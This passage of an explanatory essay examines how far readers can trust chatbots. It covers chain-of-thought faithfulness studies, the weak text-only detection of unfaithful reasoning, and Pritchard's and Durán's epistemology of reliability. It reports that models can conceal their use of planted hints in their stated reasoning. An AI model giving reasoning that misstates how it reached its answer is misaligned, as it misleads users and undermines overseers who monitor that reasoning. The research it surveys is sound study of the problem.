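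These percentages are less reliable than they look. For many of the newest models, the tests used summaries of the reasoning, because the companies don't release the full text. An AI judge decides whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and judges disagree. The LessWrong project couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the model's reasoning as much more faithful than they had, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to their figure on the same transcripts. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints also test for only one kind of unfaithfulness, and a model that conceals its use of a hint may still report accurately how it did a long calculation.

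Reading an AI's stated reasoning more carefully may not help much in judging whether it reflects how the AI reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, asked an AI judge to identify unfaithful reasoning from the text. On five sets of reasoning by a Qwen model, the judge's balanced accuracy averaged about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. A method that used the model's internal activity reached 75%, but it still makes many mistakes, and ordinary readers have no access to a chatbot's internal activity. For now, they have more to gain from checking whether the stated reasoning supports the answer than from trusting it as an account of how the chatbot got there.

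### Whether a reliable source is enough

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a reader can't gain knowledge just by trusting a chatbot, even if spot checks have shown it to be right 99% of the time on questions like theirs. On his view, knowledge has to be safe, which means that the reader couldn't easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that their lottery ticket has lost, but he denies that they know it, because the ticket would have won if just a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes care to get it right.

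He compares an unsafe source to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but comes close to failing on every jump. He argues that chatbots usually give true answers because they have learned to imitate experts, but could easily have given false ones because they are indifferent to the truth. He thinks a reader can still acquire knowledge from them by being alert to errors and checking the answer, because the belief then has independent support.

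The argument seems too general. A chatbot that might easily invent a court case could not easily get the capital of France wrong, so its answers may be safe on some questions and unsafe on others. Safety also matters less for decisions than for knowledge. Two parachutes that each fail once in 10,000 jumps are equally dangerous, even if one comes closer to failing on the other 9,999. But the one that comes closer to failing gives its owner more reason to worry that its failure rate will rise on a colder day or with a heavier jumper. Similarly, a chatbot's good record is less likely to carry over to new questions if its correct answers could easily have been wrong, and this may be the best reason for its readers to care about safety.

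Reliabilists think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán extends it to machine learning. On his account, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it has a propensity to give true outputs in most cases and not just a good record so far. The evidence for this propensity includes technical tests, how well the algorithm incorporates the relevant science, and whether other researchers have examined it and replicated its results.

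Durán uses a 2016 neural network to illustrate why a track record isn't enough. The network sorted about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with roughly 95% accuracy. Durán argues that, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances that the network could not take into account, nobody would be justified in believing that a stranger was a criminal because of its output, even though a simple inference from its record would be to trust it on the next face.

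This is a good reason to ask why a source has been right, as well as how often. But people who use commercial chatbots can't see much of the evidence he lists, because companies keep many details of how they train their models private. His definition also has the odd consequence that a hearer can be justified in believing one speaker and not another without being able to tell them apart, as in the case of Rebecca and Umar.

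The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pritchard grants that chatbots are generally reliable but denies that trusting them gives knowledge, while Durán argues that it gives justification, which usually requires less than knowledge. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes a still more modest reliabilist claim, that a reliable process gives people reasons to use its outputs in deciding what to do, though further evidence can override those reasons. A reader could have such a reason to act on a chatbot's film recommendation without knowing that the film is good.

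The reader still has to work out which answers to rely on. Karnatak and colleagues argue that good average reliability isn't enough for this, and that a system should also show users the limits of its competence when they are deciding whether to rely on it. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it marks 150 answers as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones. Only 20 of the other 850 are wrong, so an unmarked answer is about 98% likely to be right, compared with 90% if the chatbot marked none. Before relying on the marks, the reader would have to spot-check a random sample of the unmarked answers, because a chatbot can also be wrong about its own limits.
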